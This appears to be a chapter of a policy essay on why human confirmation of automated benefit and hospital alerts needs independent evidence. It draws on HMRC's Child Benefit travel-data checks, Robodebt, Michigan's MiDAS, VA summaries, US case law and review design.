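A nurse or official who confirms an output usually checks it against the source record. This can show that the program misread the record, but not that the record itself is wrong. Suppose an agency has 1,000 flags, and 600 of them rest on false records that look just like true ones. An official who sees only those records has no reason to clear any of the 600, however carefully he reads them. In the formula for when confirmation is worthwhile, the share of false outputs that the person stops would be zero, so the check would only add cost and delay.

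An independent check uses information that doesn't come from the source record. If a second source covers half of the 600 people wrongly flagged, the official can clear up to 300 of them. The other 300 would then make up 43% of the remaining 700 flags. In practice he would probably clear fewer, because the second source has its own errors. He might also clear some of the 400 people rightly flagged.

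A few false records are obviously wrong, such as a chart that gives a patient's breathing rate as 160 a minute, and software can screen these out on its own. False records that look ordinary are harder to catch, and HMRC's Child Benefit scheme produced thousands of them.

### Journeys that never happened

The Home Office's travel data come mainly from the passenger details that airlines send before departure, so someone who cancels at the last minute can appear to have left. Britain doesn't collect border-control data on people leaving, and the systems the Home Office shares data from don't include its records of arrivals. HMRC received matches based only on flights, so a parent who flew out and came home by ferry appeared to be still abroad, as did one who landed in Dublin and drove home to Northern Ireland.

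Some of the parents had never taken the trips they booked. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes a woman whose child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate, and another who missed a trip to Portugal because she was in intensive care with sepsis. The airlines may have recorded both bookings correctly, but HMRC was wrong to treat a booking as evidence of where someone lived.

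HMRC knew about these gaps, and the Home Office had advised that the data could only be a starting point for enquiries. In the 2024 pilot, a random sample of 200,000 claimants produced 4,262 matches. Staff removed 79 under the routine exclusions, and the payroll check described earlier removed another 527.

Payroll records come from employers, so they are independent of the travel data, but they don't cover self-employed people or parents without a job. HMRC suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 claimants and eventually found that 1,411 of them were eligible. The payroll check had identified only about 27% of the eligible people among the matches.

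Nearly two in five of the families who lost payments in the pilot were therefore entitled to them. HMRC still considered the pilot a success because it found an ineligible claimant in 61% of the pilot's enquiries, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit checks. According to the National Audit Office, HMRC estimated that the pilot had prevented about £15 million in wrong payments and that the full scheme would save £14 for every £1 spent. The government usually expects a saving of at least £3 per £1.

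At a workshop in May 2025, staff from operations, analysis and policy decided to leave the payroll check until the end. HMRC did not formally assess the risk, and no single senior official was responsible for the scheme. When MPs asked about the decision, HMRC's chief executive said the aim had been to streamline the work, according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

The Home Office searched five years of travel data for the first rollout, compared with 12 months for the pilot. HMRC hadn't planned this change and noticed it only after the rollout had begun. Some families came under suspicion because of an absence that had ended before their child was born, which HMRC could have seen from its own records.

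In November 2025 HMRC assured MPs that it took no automated decisions to end entitlement, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (2025). HMRC had removed the independent information from the process, but it said staff still suspended the payments, so a rule that only required human confirmation would have changed nothing.

Families in Northern Ireland fared worst. HMRC opened enquiries into 826 of them and found 744, or 90%, eligible, according to a letter from its chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026). Jonathan Athow, another senior official, told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases there, perhaps too few for the problem to show. A random sample can estimate the average error rate well but can easily miss a fault that affects a small group. HMRC could have foreseen this problem without a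 larger sample, because people can drive across the Irish border.

### The letters and the redress

HMRC's first letter asked claimants for return tickets, bank statements, a letter from the child's school and a summary from the family doctor as proof that they lived in the UK. This evidence was independent of the travel data, but some innocent people could not supply it, such as a parent who had no return ticket because they never boarded the plane.

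People who seemed to have gone to a country in the European Economic Area received a 14-page letter with 73 questions, compared with 14 in the pilot. HMRC can't say how many people received this letter but believes most did. It had not tested the form or consulted its own customer service specialists, and had predicted only a small administrative burden for eligible claimants.

Calls from claimants rose from 132 in the week of 15 September to 3,205 in the week of 27 October. HMRC learned of the problem around mid-October. It still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week of 20 October, more than in any other week, before stopping at the end of the month.

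HMRC then apologised and gave people four more weeks to respond. After a belated payroll check, it restored payments to 5,327 families, about 38% of everyone it had found eligible by April 2026. An earlier check would probably have identified more, since HMRC had already cleared some people before it ran this one. But even a prompt check would have missed many eligible parents, and HMRC would have had to ask them where they lived.

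HMRC backdated the payments it restored. By the end of December it had closed 93% of the cases in which it found the claimant eligible, but it could not tell the auditors how long, on average, families had gone without money. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, or about £63 each. HMRC cited the low level of compensation as a good sign, but people had to show financial loss or distress to receive it, and a parent who has just answered 73 questions may not want to start another claim.

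### A month's notice

HMRC restarted the scheme in March 2026 with the payroll check restored as the first step. The Home Office now includes ferry and rail journeys in its matching. HMRC leaves out people from Northern Ireland who travel to Ireland, and parents whose absence ended before the child was born. Everyone else gets the month's notice described earlier.

HMRC also reduced the evidence it asks for to bank statements and travel documents, and people who did not travel as planned can say so on the form. People have been able to send evidence online since April. HMRC began with 50 new cases a week, and a separate team checked how staff handled every case.

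By 27 July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries and closed about 650 of them, according to Marks. Almost half of the closed cases involved an ineligible claimant, compared with 39% in the first rollout. The higher share is encouraging but very provisional, because the cases that close first may not resemble the rest.

A month's notice before stopping Child Benefit would have cost HMRC about £1 million, less than 2% of the £60 million it says the rollout saved. This estimate assumes that each of the 9,300 families HMRC eventually found ineligible had one child and received one more monthly payment, which was about £113 during the first rollout. HMRC might also have recovered some of this money as overpayments.

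The £60 million saving is an estimate. It comes to about £6,500 for each ineligible family, nearly five years of payments for one child, so it presumably includes money that HMRC would otherwise have paid in later years. Even if the true saving was only £12 million, a month's notice would have cost less than a tenth of that.

Again assuming one child per family, HMRC withheld about £1.6 million from roughly 14,400 eligible families for each month of suspension. This was more than it withheld from ineligible families, although it had to pay the eligible families back.

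HMRC suspended payments first because this would prompt people to get in touch, according to an internal report obtained by The Detail. The suspensions probably did, but HMRC can get much the same result by sending a letter and suspending the payment only if nobody replies.

The redesign will probably reduce the savings. HMRC had expected to save £128 million in the first year and £366 million over five years, but Marks now expects less than the published estimate of about £350 million. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is considering searching a longer period of travel data. It promises to exclude absences before the Child Benefit award, but parents would still find older journeys harder to document.

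### Why the counts of wrongly flagged families differ

The travel match looks either hopeless or quite good, depending on which published figures for the first rollout one uses.

| Figures | Eligible | Ineligible | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMRC's first count for the end of December 2025 | 17,048 | 1,109 | About 5,600 |
| HMRC's corrected count for the same date | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
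| National Audit Office, April 2026 | 14,156 | 9,010 | 628 |
| HMRC, 27 July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

Early press reports used HMRC's interim counts. In November, Civil Service World's *HMRC dubbed ‘cavalier’ over Child Benefit fraud crackdown* quoted a figure of 15%, which matches the 3,673 people HMRC had found eligible by the end of October. Two months later, Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error* reported a much larger number. The Detail gave the number of ineligible claimants as 1,019, but HMRC had told MPs it was 1,109.

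The December count was too high because HMRC had included cases that it had assessed for risk but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). Removing them lowered the number of eligible claimants by more than 4,000.

Timing distorted the figures even more. A parent who is still in Britain has a strong reason to reply quickly, and HMRC can then close the case. If a parent doesn't reply, HMRC closes the case only after the deadlines have passed. The number of people it judged ineligible therefore rose from about 1,000 at the end of December to 9,600 at the end of February, while the number it judged eligible rose by only 900.

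HMRC's chief executive told MPs in January that the people in the open cases had not responded to letters or calls and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country. Many of the 9,300 decisions therefore probably rest on the travel match and the claimant's silence. Most may still be right, since few parents in Britain would ignore the loss of their Child Benefit for months. But silence isn't an independent check, because someone who has moved within Britain may not receive the letter either. The ineligible total had fallen by about 300 by July, apparently because people asked HMRC to reconsider.

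The auditors and HMRC also calculated their percentages from different totals. For the pilot, HMRC's 61% is the share of enquiries that found an ineligible claimant. The National Audit Office's 54% includes in its total the matches that the payroll check removed before any enquiry. For the first rollout, the auditors' 38% is a share of all 23,794 cases in April, and HMRC's 39% is of the cases it had closed by July.

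The National Audit Office's press release *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* mentions only "over 8000" eligible claimants who lost payments. It seems to leave out the 5,327 whom the payroll check cleared after they had lost their payments. The best current figure is about 14,400 of the 23,700 closed cases, or 61%.

### Robodebt's averages

In Robodebt, the Australian scheme that wrongly demanded money from benefit recipients, the records were often correct but did not show how much a person earned in each fortnight, which their benefit depended on. The tax office told the benefits agency only what an employer had paid the person over a longer period, often a full year. If the person didn't supply payslips or other details, the agency spread the total evenly over the fortnights in that period.

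Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, then loses her job and claims a benefit from January to June. She truthfully reports no earnings while on the benefit. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights, so she seems to have earned A$1,000 in each. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar above A$150, the program calculates an overpayment of A$425 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights she appears to owe A$5,525, although she owes nothing.

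An official who confirmed this debt from the same two figures would see a woman with A$26,000 of income who had reported none, and repeating the calculation would give the same answer. Her payslips or bank statements would show the error. Before the scheme, staff had investigated such discrepancies and could ask employers for payroll records. Robodebt made recipients find the evidence, sometimes for jobs they had held years earlier, and treated the average as correct if they couldn't.

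In November 2019 the government conceded, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, that it could not establish her debt by averaging. In 2021 a federal court judge approved a class-action settlement and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

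Asking the person concerned helped many of HMRC's claimants, but the case also suggests that this works only if the person receives the question and can still find the proof. An agency that can get payroll records from an employer should do so before asking the person.

### A summary that leaves something out

A summary can also mislead a reviewer even when the record behind it is sound. In December 2021, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) introduced a tool called Automated Decision Support for some disability claims. It collects a veteran's medical records, scans them for keywords and measurements, and writes a summary. It also decides whether the claim is ready for a decision or the veteran needs another examination. A human rater then uses the summary to decide the claim, unlike with the automatic survivor grants discussed earlier.

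The Beam, an investigative newsroom at Arizona State University, found that errors in gathering evidence increased as VA expanded the tool. VA counted more than 66,000 such errors in fiscal year 2021 and over 329,000 in 2026. The share of decisions that senior reviewers sent back for more evidence and reconsideration rose from about 23% to 35%.

VA denies that the tool is responsible. Its press secretary said there was "no evidence" of this and that reviewers were finding more errors because four times as many denials reached them as in 2020. That could explain most of the rise in the total, but not why reviewers also sent back a larger share of the denials. He didn't address that question when The Beam raised it.

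A higher share doesn't prove that the tool caused the increase either. Different veterans may be appealing, or their claims may have become more complex, particularly since Congress extended benefits for toxic exposure in 2022. VA's published figures don't separate human mistakes from automated ones. VA also counts these errors only when a veteran appeals, so nobody knows how common they are in other claims. Because the tool handles only certain conditions, VA could produce much better evidence than either side has offered by comparing how errors changed after its introduction for those conditions and for the ones staff still handled alone.

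In 2025 a judge at the Board of Veterans' Appeals found "significant discrepancies" between an automated summary and a veteran's treatment records from his service. VA had refused his asthma claim without an asthma examination, and the judge sent the claim back. That year, employees at three regional offices told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the automated tool often missed important details.

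A rater who reads only the summary can't notice what it omits. Reading the original file would expose the omission, but finding a mistake by the doctor who wrote the file would require a new examination of the veteran. VA wants to use the tool on 90% of claims by the end of 2027. It should first have people compare the summaries with the full files in a random sample of claims.

### Laws that require a second source

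The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 requires American agencies to check some database matches independently by investigating the specific information they mean to act on. For income or assets, the agency must establish the amount, whether the person could actually use it, and when they had it. An average of a year's earnings would hardly meet the last requirement, because it does not show when the person had the money.

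The agency must also send the person its findings and explain how to contest them. Unless the benefit programme sets its own deadline, the person has 30 days to respond before the agency reduces or stops the payment. HMRC's new notice period is almost the same.

An agency can skip the verification step if its Data Integrity Board, a group of senior officials who oversee matching, approves. The data must be limited to people's identities and the amounts that a federal benefit programme has paid them, and the board must be highly confident that the data are accurate. This exception is sensible, since the agency that sent a payment should know its amount. Travel data would not qualify. The person must still receive notice, which gives some protection if the board is wrong.

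Police in the United States follow a faster version of this rule. Their agencies share warrants and reports of stolen property through the FBI's National Crime Information Center. When an officer's search finds a match, the FBI requires the officer's agency to confirm it with the agency that entered the record before making an arrest based on it. The agency that entered the record checks that the person is the one named in the warrant and that the warrant is still in force. It must reply to an urgent request within ten minutes and to a routine one within an hour, and it must have someone available day and night.

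An Alabama case, *Herring v. United States* (2009), shows why the second agency has to check more than its computer records. An investigator asked a neighbouring county whether Bennie Herring was wanted. The clerk there found an active warrant in her database, and the investigator set off to arrest him. The clerk then looked for the paper warrant to fax over, couldn't find it, and learned from the court that it had been recalled five months earlier. She called back within about 15 minutes, but by then officers had arrested Herring and found drugs and a gun.

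The Supreme Court voted five to four to allow prosecutors to use the evidence. The clerk's first answer had only repeated the false record, and her second came from an independent source but arrived after the arrest. A confirmation rule for such matches has to specify what the other agency must check and require the officer to wait for the answer, but a wanted person may drive away in those 15 minutes.

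### Vital signs that are late, mistyped or wrong

Hospital alerts depend on readings that can be entered late or incorrectly. A nurse may measure a patient's blood pressure at eight o'clock and enter it in the chart at half past nine. The alert then comes 90 minutes late, and the patient may have recovered or become much worse by then. Someone may also type a temperature of 36.8°C as 38.6°C, which records a normal temperature as a fever.

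A nurse who screens alerts remotely reads the same chart the program used. She may suspect a mistake if one reading doesn't fit with the others, but she has to telephone the ward to have the patient's temperature taken. A bedside nurse can repeat most measurements in a couple of minutes, so independent checks are much easier in a hospital than in a benefits office. A hospital that requires staff to confirm an alert should therefore tell them to measure again rather than reread the chart. If the patient looks very ill, staff can call the team first and repeat the measurement while they wait.

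Repeating a measurement doesn't help if the method is at fault. In *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (2020), Sjoding and colleagues compared pulse oximeters, which shine light through a finger to estimate oxygen, with direct measurements from arterial blood. At one hospital, when the oximeter showed an apparently safe 92% to 96%, the blood measurement was below 88% in about 12% of readings from Black patients and 4% of those from white patients. Waiting to see whether a reading persists, as the Bengaluru system does, will catch a probe that slips for a moment. But an oximeter that reads too high for a particular patient may keep doing so, and a second oximeter of the same type may make the same error, so the independent check in this case is a blood sample.

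False readings of this kind are especially dangerous because they prevent alerts. Breathing rates are another example. To measure them properly, a nurse has to watch the patient's chest and count, but busy staff often estimate. In *Is everyone really breathing 20 times a minute?*, Badawy and colleagues (2017) examined records from almost 37,000 hospital stays and found that the charted rates clustered at 18 and 20 breaths a minute. The Saudi sepsis program gives a point only at 22 or more. If a patient is breathing 26 times a minute and the nurse enters 20, the program gives no point for breathing and may never issue an alert. Wards can find such errors by having a second person count the breaths of randomly chosen patients, including those whose charts look normal.

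## What a review procedure needs, before and after the effect

An agency that asks a claimant about a doubtful record must decide whether to keep paying until the claimant answers. The US Supreme Court reached opposite conclusions for two kinds of benefit, and its reasons are useful well beyond American law.

### Two decisions on timing

When the Supreme Court decided *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City officials already confirmed every welfare termination. A caseworker who doubted that a recipient was still eligible had to discuss those doubts with the recipient, and a supervisor had to agree that aid should end. The recipient then got a letter with the reasons and had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the written record. If that official agreed, aid stopped, and the recipient could have a full hearing afterwards.

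Up to three officials could therefore consider a case before anyone lost money, yet the Court found this inadequate. Recipients could not speak to the person who made the final decision or question the witnesses against them. Many could not write well enough to argue on paper, and the caseworker who had gathered the evidence against them could hardly be trusted to present their side. A mistake would also deprive a recipient of "the very means by which to live while he waits". State rules required a hearing within ten working days of a request, but the officials' lawyer conceded that the state did not meet its time limits.

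*Goldberg* required an impartial official who had not taken part in the original decision to hear the recipient and then give brief reasons, but it did not require a trial.

In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before holding a hearing. George Eldridge had received benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire and obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant. It then told him why it thought his disability had ended and let him reply in writing before it ended his benefits.

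The Court weighed how much the person could lose against how much an additional safeguard would burden the public. It also considered how likely the existing procedure was to produce an error and how much the safeguard would help. These factors are close to the quantities in the earlier formula for confirmation, though the Court put no numbers on them.

The two cases came out differently mainly because the claimants' needs and the type of evidence differed. Welfare went only to people with almost nothing, whereas some disabled workers had savings or another earner in the family. A welfare decision may also depend on whether an official believes the claimant, while disability decisions usually rest on medical reports, which an official can assess without meeting the claimant.

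The point about evidence is stronger than the one about need. The median disabled worker's family had only $940 in cash and investments in 1965. Someone too ill to work can't take a temporary job while waiting for a decision after a hearing, and that wait was more than a year. Justice William Brennan noted in dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to creditors, and that the parents and children were sleeping in one bed.

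A rule based on typical need will miss families who need the money more than most recipients do. British parents, for example, can claim Child Benefit whatever they earn, so losing it would seem less urgent on the Court's reasoning, but some of them rely on it for food. It is easier to ask what evidence would settle the case. If the case depends on why someone missed an appointment or whether they boarded a plane, an official needs to hear from them before the payments stop.

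The two sides in *Mathews* also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Eldridge's supporters noted that 58.6% of appeals succeeded at the hearing stage. The government divided successful appeals by all decisions to refuse or end benefits and got 12.2%, or 3.3% after leaving out mistakes that a quicker internal review had corrected. The Court thought the highest figure overstated the problem. But the government's method counts every decision that nobody appealed as correct, an assumption that later proved badly wrong in Michigan.

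Even Eldridge, who lost, had seen the agency's reasons and answered them before his benefit stopped. Many people in Michigan had no such chance.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to detect fraud. The system cost $47 million, and the agency had laid off about a third of its workforce the year before, according to Bridge Michigan.

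MiDAS compared claimants' reports with other records and, like Robodebt, sometimes spread a person's earnings evenly over a longer period. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that didn't explain the suspicion. According to Midpage's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a summary of an appeal court case, the program recorded fraud if the claimant didn't reply or chose any affirmative answer, and nobody reviewed the finding. Benefits stopped at once. The state then imposed a fourfold penalty and took money from wages and tax refunds.

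Northern Express describes a woman whose part-time employer paid her every two weeks. She halved each payment to report her weekly income, while the employer reported what she had earned each week. If she had earned $250 one week and $150 the next, for example, she would have reported $200 for both. MiDAS treated the mismatch as fraud. She needed a year and a half to clear her name and learned the details of the accusation only at the end. She could probably have explained the mismatch in one telephone call.

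David Vela, whose account appears in Michigan Public (2022), had no chance to explain because the agency wrote to the wrong address. It found against him by default and eventually demanded more than $25,000.

The best-known figure about MiDAS, that 93% of its fraud findings were wrong, comes from a review by the agency itself with the US Department of Labor. The Contrarian wrongly credits it to an audit. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the reviewers examined 22,427 of 53,633 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them. The state auditor separately looked at appeals and found that only 8% upheld the fraud finding, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

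A fuller review in 2017 covered 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 43,928 of them, or 70%. The method the government used in *Mathews* would have counted all of these as correct.

In the same review, the agency reversed 85% of the fraud findings that MiDAS had made alone and 44% of those it had referred to an investigator, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). Investigators probably stopped some false accusations, although 44% is still a terrible reversal rate for accusations of fraud. Part of the difference may also come from the kind of case investigators received, since cases were not assigned to them at random.

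The agency's own explanation of its reversals shows why investigators missed so much. Its interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covers 14,454 cases with some staff involvement. The agency had reversed 47.5% of them. In 72% of those reversals, it had averaged wages over a whole quarter, so about a third of all these cases rested on a method that the Department of Labor later disallowed. Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. In 7.5%, the information had arrived after the decision, and nobody had gone back to it.

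A reversal doesn't prove that the claimant was innocent. The agency dropped the cases based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly wages, and employers often didn't. Some of these claimants may have worked in weeks when they claimed benefits, but the agency couldn't show it, and that was a good reason not to accuse them.

### What the state could and couldn't repair

Michigan stopped letting the program decide fraud cases by itself in August 2015. Two years later it announced refunds of $20.8 million and had dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to the Associated Press's *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017). In February 2019 the agency was still trying to find about 500 people it owed money, as *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019) shows.

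A class action led to a separate $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, or roughly $6,700 each before legal costs. The court gave final approval in January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*), more than eight years after the automatic findings ended. Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, said in *State of Michigan Announces Court Approval of the Bauserman UIA False Fraud* (2023) that the money "cannot undo the hardships". One state senator said families had gone bankrupt and lost property.

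Omega Young, the Indiana cancer patient, won her appeal the day after she died. Hers is the clearest case of a review that succeeded but did nothing for the person concerned. Virginia Eubanks tells her story in *Automating Inequality* (2018). Young had phoned to say she was in hospital and would miss her appointment, but the state still cut off her benefits for failing to cooperate. She could no longer afford her medicines and lost her free transport to medical appointments. The case can't show that losing benefits shortened her life, since she was already gravely ill. It does show that someone had the decisive fact before her benefits stopped, and that the procedure didn't take it into account.

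### New Zealand's unprocessed forms

In New Zealand in 2026, the human step itself caused people to lose money. *Appendix 1*, MSD's design document for its annual reviews, sets out what happens if a claimant confirms their details, reports a change, asks for more time or says nothing, but it doesn't cover what happens if staff are late.

When staff fell behind, people who had returned their forms lost payments along with those who hadn't. The risk was mainly to people who honestly reported a change, because their forms had to wait for a staff member. By September the ministry had done about 137,000 reviews, and its backlog had led to roughly one wrongful suspension for every ten reviews. Most of these suspensions cost people modest sums, but the highest arrears for a main benefit came to nearly NZ$3,000, according to Waatea News' *MSD knew within two days*.

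The ministry had reason to expect this. In June 2025, nine months before the new reviews began, it answered a member of the public who had asked about people losing payments after returning their forms on time. MSD's *Official Information Act request* (2025) states that the ministry had no tracking system to confirm whether forms had come back and no official advice on preventing such suspensions. The ministry encouraged people to reply within 25 working days "to allow the completion of processing", so the time claimants had to return their forms also had to cover the time staff needed to process them.

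Green MP Ricardo Menéndez March blamed software that "spams beneficiaries" when there are too few staff to read their replies. More staff would have helped, but the ministry could also have paused the deadline for cutting off payments when a form arrived, so that payments continued however long the queue became.

In Britain, by contrast, nobody would lose Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit, because the agency is behind on reviews. The country is short of health professionals to review awards, and *Minutes of the meeting held on 4 March* describes planned regulations that would give the government a lawful way to extend existing ones. Some people would go on receiving too much, and others whose health has worsened might have to wait for an increase.

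### Before a payment stops

The person who decides should have the power to refuse, and the claimant should know how to reach them. New Zealand provides some evidence that the power to refuse makes a difference. Around 2018, its welfare agency began to require a second, senior person to approve each suspension, and suspensions fell from just over 100 a day to about 80, according to an editorial in the Otago Daily Times. The new approvers may have refused some suspensions, or staff may have stopped proposing weak cases. The government was also trying to reduce sanctions at the time. Nobody reported whether the avoided suspensions would have been wrong.

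*Goldberg* adds that the reviewer should not have made the original recommendation. The reviewer also needs information from outside the system's output, as HMRC's redesigned travel checks now provide. In Michigan, that meant weekly wages from the employer or an explanation from the claimant.

A layperson can answer a notice only if it states the particular fact in dispute. In a better letter, the agency would have given the Michigan woman the wages she and her employer had reported for each week, asked whether she was paid every two weeks, and told her that a payslip would settle the matter. It would also have given her the date her benefit might stop and the telephone number of someone who could change the decision. People should be able to answer by telephone or in person, since the Court's observation about written replies still holds for many claimants.

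The official should then record what they decided and which evidence they relied on. *Goldberg* requires no more than this, and two sentences will often do. "Reviewed and approved" would not be enough, because it could describe any case. To write "the employer confirmed that she worked 30 hours in the week of 3 March", the official has to find that out first.

Every step also needs a time limit, and what should happen when it passes depends on who has failed to respond.

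| Who has not responded | Benefits office | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The claimant or patient | Try to reach them another way, then suspend the payment without ending the entitlement | Examine the patient anyway |
| Staff | Keep paying and give the case to another official | Send the alert to the next person |
| Another organisation, such as an employer or laboratory | Keep paying, because its silence says nothing about the claimant | Let the doctor decide whether to treat before the result arrives |

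If payments continue while staff are late, the agency bears the cost of the delay, and it is able to reduce that delay. Under New Zealand's arrangement, the ministry saved money for as long as it left its post unopened, at least until it paid the arrears.

### Paying while the dispute lasts

*Goldberg* requires welfare payments to continue until a claimant who disputes the decision has had a hearing. Justice Hugo Black objected in his dissent that the state would have to keep paying people it believed were not entitled, and that many of them could never repay the money. The majority in *Mathews* shared some of this worry. It expected most people to appeal if payments continued in the meantime, and warned that the cost might come out of other claimants' benefits.

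The seriousness of this objection depends mostly on how long people wait for a hearing. Suppose 1,000 people who each receive £100 a week dispute a decision to stop their payments, and half of them are right. If the wait is four weeks and payments continue, the agency pays £200,000 to people who aren't entitled to it. If payments stop, the 500 people who are entitled go without the same amount in total. With a year's wait, as in Eldridge's time, each figure rises to £2.6 million. Since a long wait is expensive for either the agency or the claimants, an agency that finds continued payment too costly should first try to hold hearings sooner.

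Continued payment can also save work. The Court pointed out in *Goldberg* that a state doesn't need a preliminary hearing if it keeps paying until the full one. For a fraud penalty or an alleged overpayment, the agency should likewise wait for the hearing before taking anything from wages or tax refunds.

### Restoring a payment quickly

Some payments will stop wrongly even under a good procedure, and an agency can't restore them quickly if it doesn't know which they are. New Zealand's ministry had to check 51,000 files by hand to count the people its backlog had harmed. Before that count, Prime Minister Christopher Luxon told Parliament that no one had lost a main benefit because of delays. Louise Upston, the responsible minister, first gave the same answer and later said "Possibly", according to the Otago Daily Times. 1News' *Another apology from Luxon after beneficiaries miss out* (2026)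 reports that Luxon maintained his statement had been correct at the time.

An agency should log the reason for every suspension and the date each reply arrives. A daily search for people who have replied but lost their payment would then take minutes. Staff could restore those payments the same day and check the forms afterwards, since the claimants have done what the agency asked.

A review procedure also needs someone to look for patterns in complaints. In a separate fault, New Zealand's reviews stopped winter heating payments to 16,270 pensioners because the ministry had left an exemption out of the law. A staff member queried this on 30 April, two days after the payments began. According to Waatea News, the ministry handled that query and later ones individually, replying that the system was working as intended. Senior leaders learned of the problem on 13 August, when much of the winter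 was over.

New Zealand's law provides no compensation beyond the arrears, so families pay late fees and borrowing costs themselves. An agency could add a small fixed sum for each week of wrongful suspension, without asking for receipts, so that people don't have to make a second claim.

### Planted test cases

An agency can test whether reviewers catch errors by giving them some cases whose answers it already knows. Airports do this with threat image projection, in which software adds a picture of a knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. If the screener misses it, the software reveals the test and records the miss.

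A benefits agency could create fictitious claimants in the same way. One file might contain an error that careful reading would catch, such as an absence that ended before the claim began. Another might look sound until the official telephones the claimant, played by a colleague, and hears about a hospital stay. A third could include a form returned on time, to test whether the payment stops while the form is in a queue. The agency must remove each case before it affects real payments or statistics.

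The test also needs files in which the program is right. Otherwise an official who rejects every output would get a perfect score.

Errors planted to test reviewers should be about as rare as real ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched cluttered images for objects. They missed 7% of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewers who meet a planted error every few files will probably be more alert than usual, and the agency will overestimate how many real errors they catch.

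However, rare errors take time to accumulate. If one file in 100 contains an error, an office has to review about 5,000 files to encounter 50 errors. If its staff catch 40 of them, the estimated catch rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 67% and 89%. That estimate is precise enough to tell a working check from a useless one, but not to rank individual officials.

Planted cases can only test for mistakes that someone has thought of. Michigan would have had to invent a test claimant with fortnightly pay to discover that its program misread such claimants. Agencies therefore also need to check real decisions at random.

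### Alerts that staff miss or dismiss

Hospitals should be much more cautious about planting false alerts, because a nurse who responds to one leaves a real patient. They can instead test staff in simulations, as the Imperial College researchers did with unsafe doses, and check separately that pages reach the right people at night.

On the ward, escalation is the counterpart of continued payment. If the bedside nurse doesn't answer a serious alert within, say, ten minutes, the system sends it to the charge nurse, and after another ten minutes without an answer, to the rapid response team. If each nurse answers 80% of alerts in time, 4% reach the team. The real figure will be higher, because an emergency that keeps one nurse from answering often occupies the other too. Escalation also adds to alarm fatigue, so a hospital should reserve it for the highest scores.

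Clinicians sometimes dismiss alerts just to clear the screen, so dismissing one shouldn't end the process. The system could wait for a new set of vital signs and alert the next person if none appears within an hour. Staff who dismiss an alert can record a brief reason, such as "fast breathing is normal for this patient", which would help the next shift and a later audit.

Patients and families may notice something that staff have overlooked. Under Martha's Rule, which the National Health Service in England began to introduce in 2024, they can ask for an urgent review by a different team at any hour. The rule is named after Martha Mills, a 13-year-old who died of sepsis in 2021 after doctors failed to act on her family's concerns. It is the closest thing a ward has to a hearing, though it depends on the patient being well enough to call or having a relative present who can.

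An audit should look at the alerts that staff dismissed. Suppose a hospital dismisses 10,000 alerts a year, and doctors check a random 300 and find that six of the patients had sepsis. That suggests about 200 such patients a year, although the true number could plausibly be from about 90 to 430. The auditors should first judge each dismissal using only what staff knew at the time, and then check what happened to the patient. If staff expect punishment whenever a patient they cleared turns out to be ill, they may protect themselves by confirming every alert, and more patients will receive antibiotics they don't need.

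To find the cases the program missed, auditors have to start with patients who died, had a cardiac arrest or went to intensive care unexpectedly, and check whether an alert came in time to help. Hospitals can do this more easily than benefits agencies because patients who deteriorate usually come to someone's attention, while a person the benefits program wrongly passes over has no reason to get in touch.
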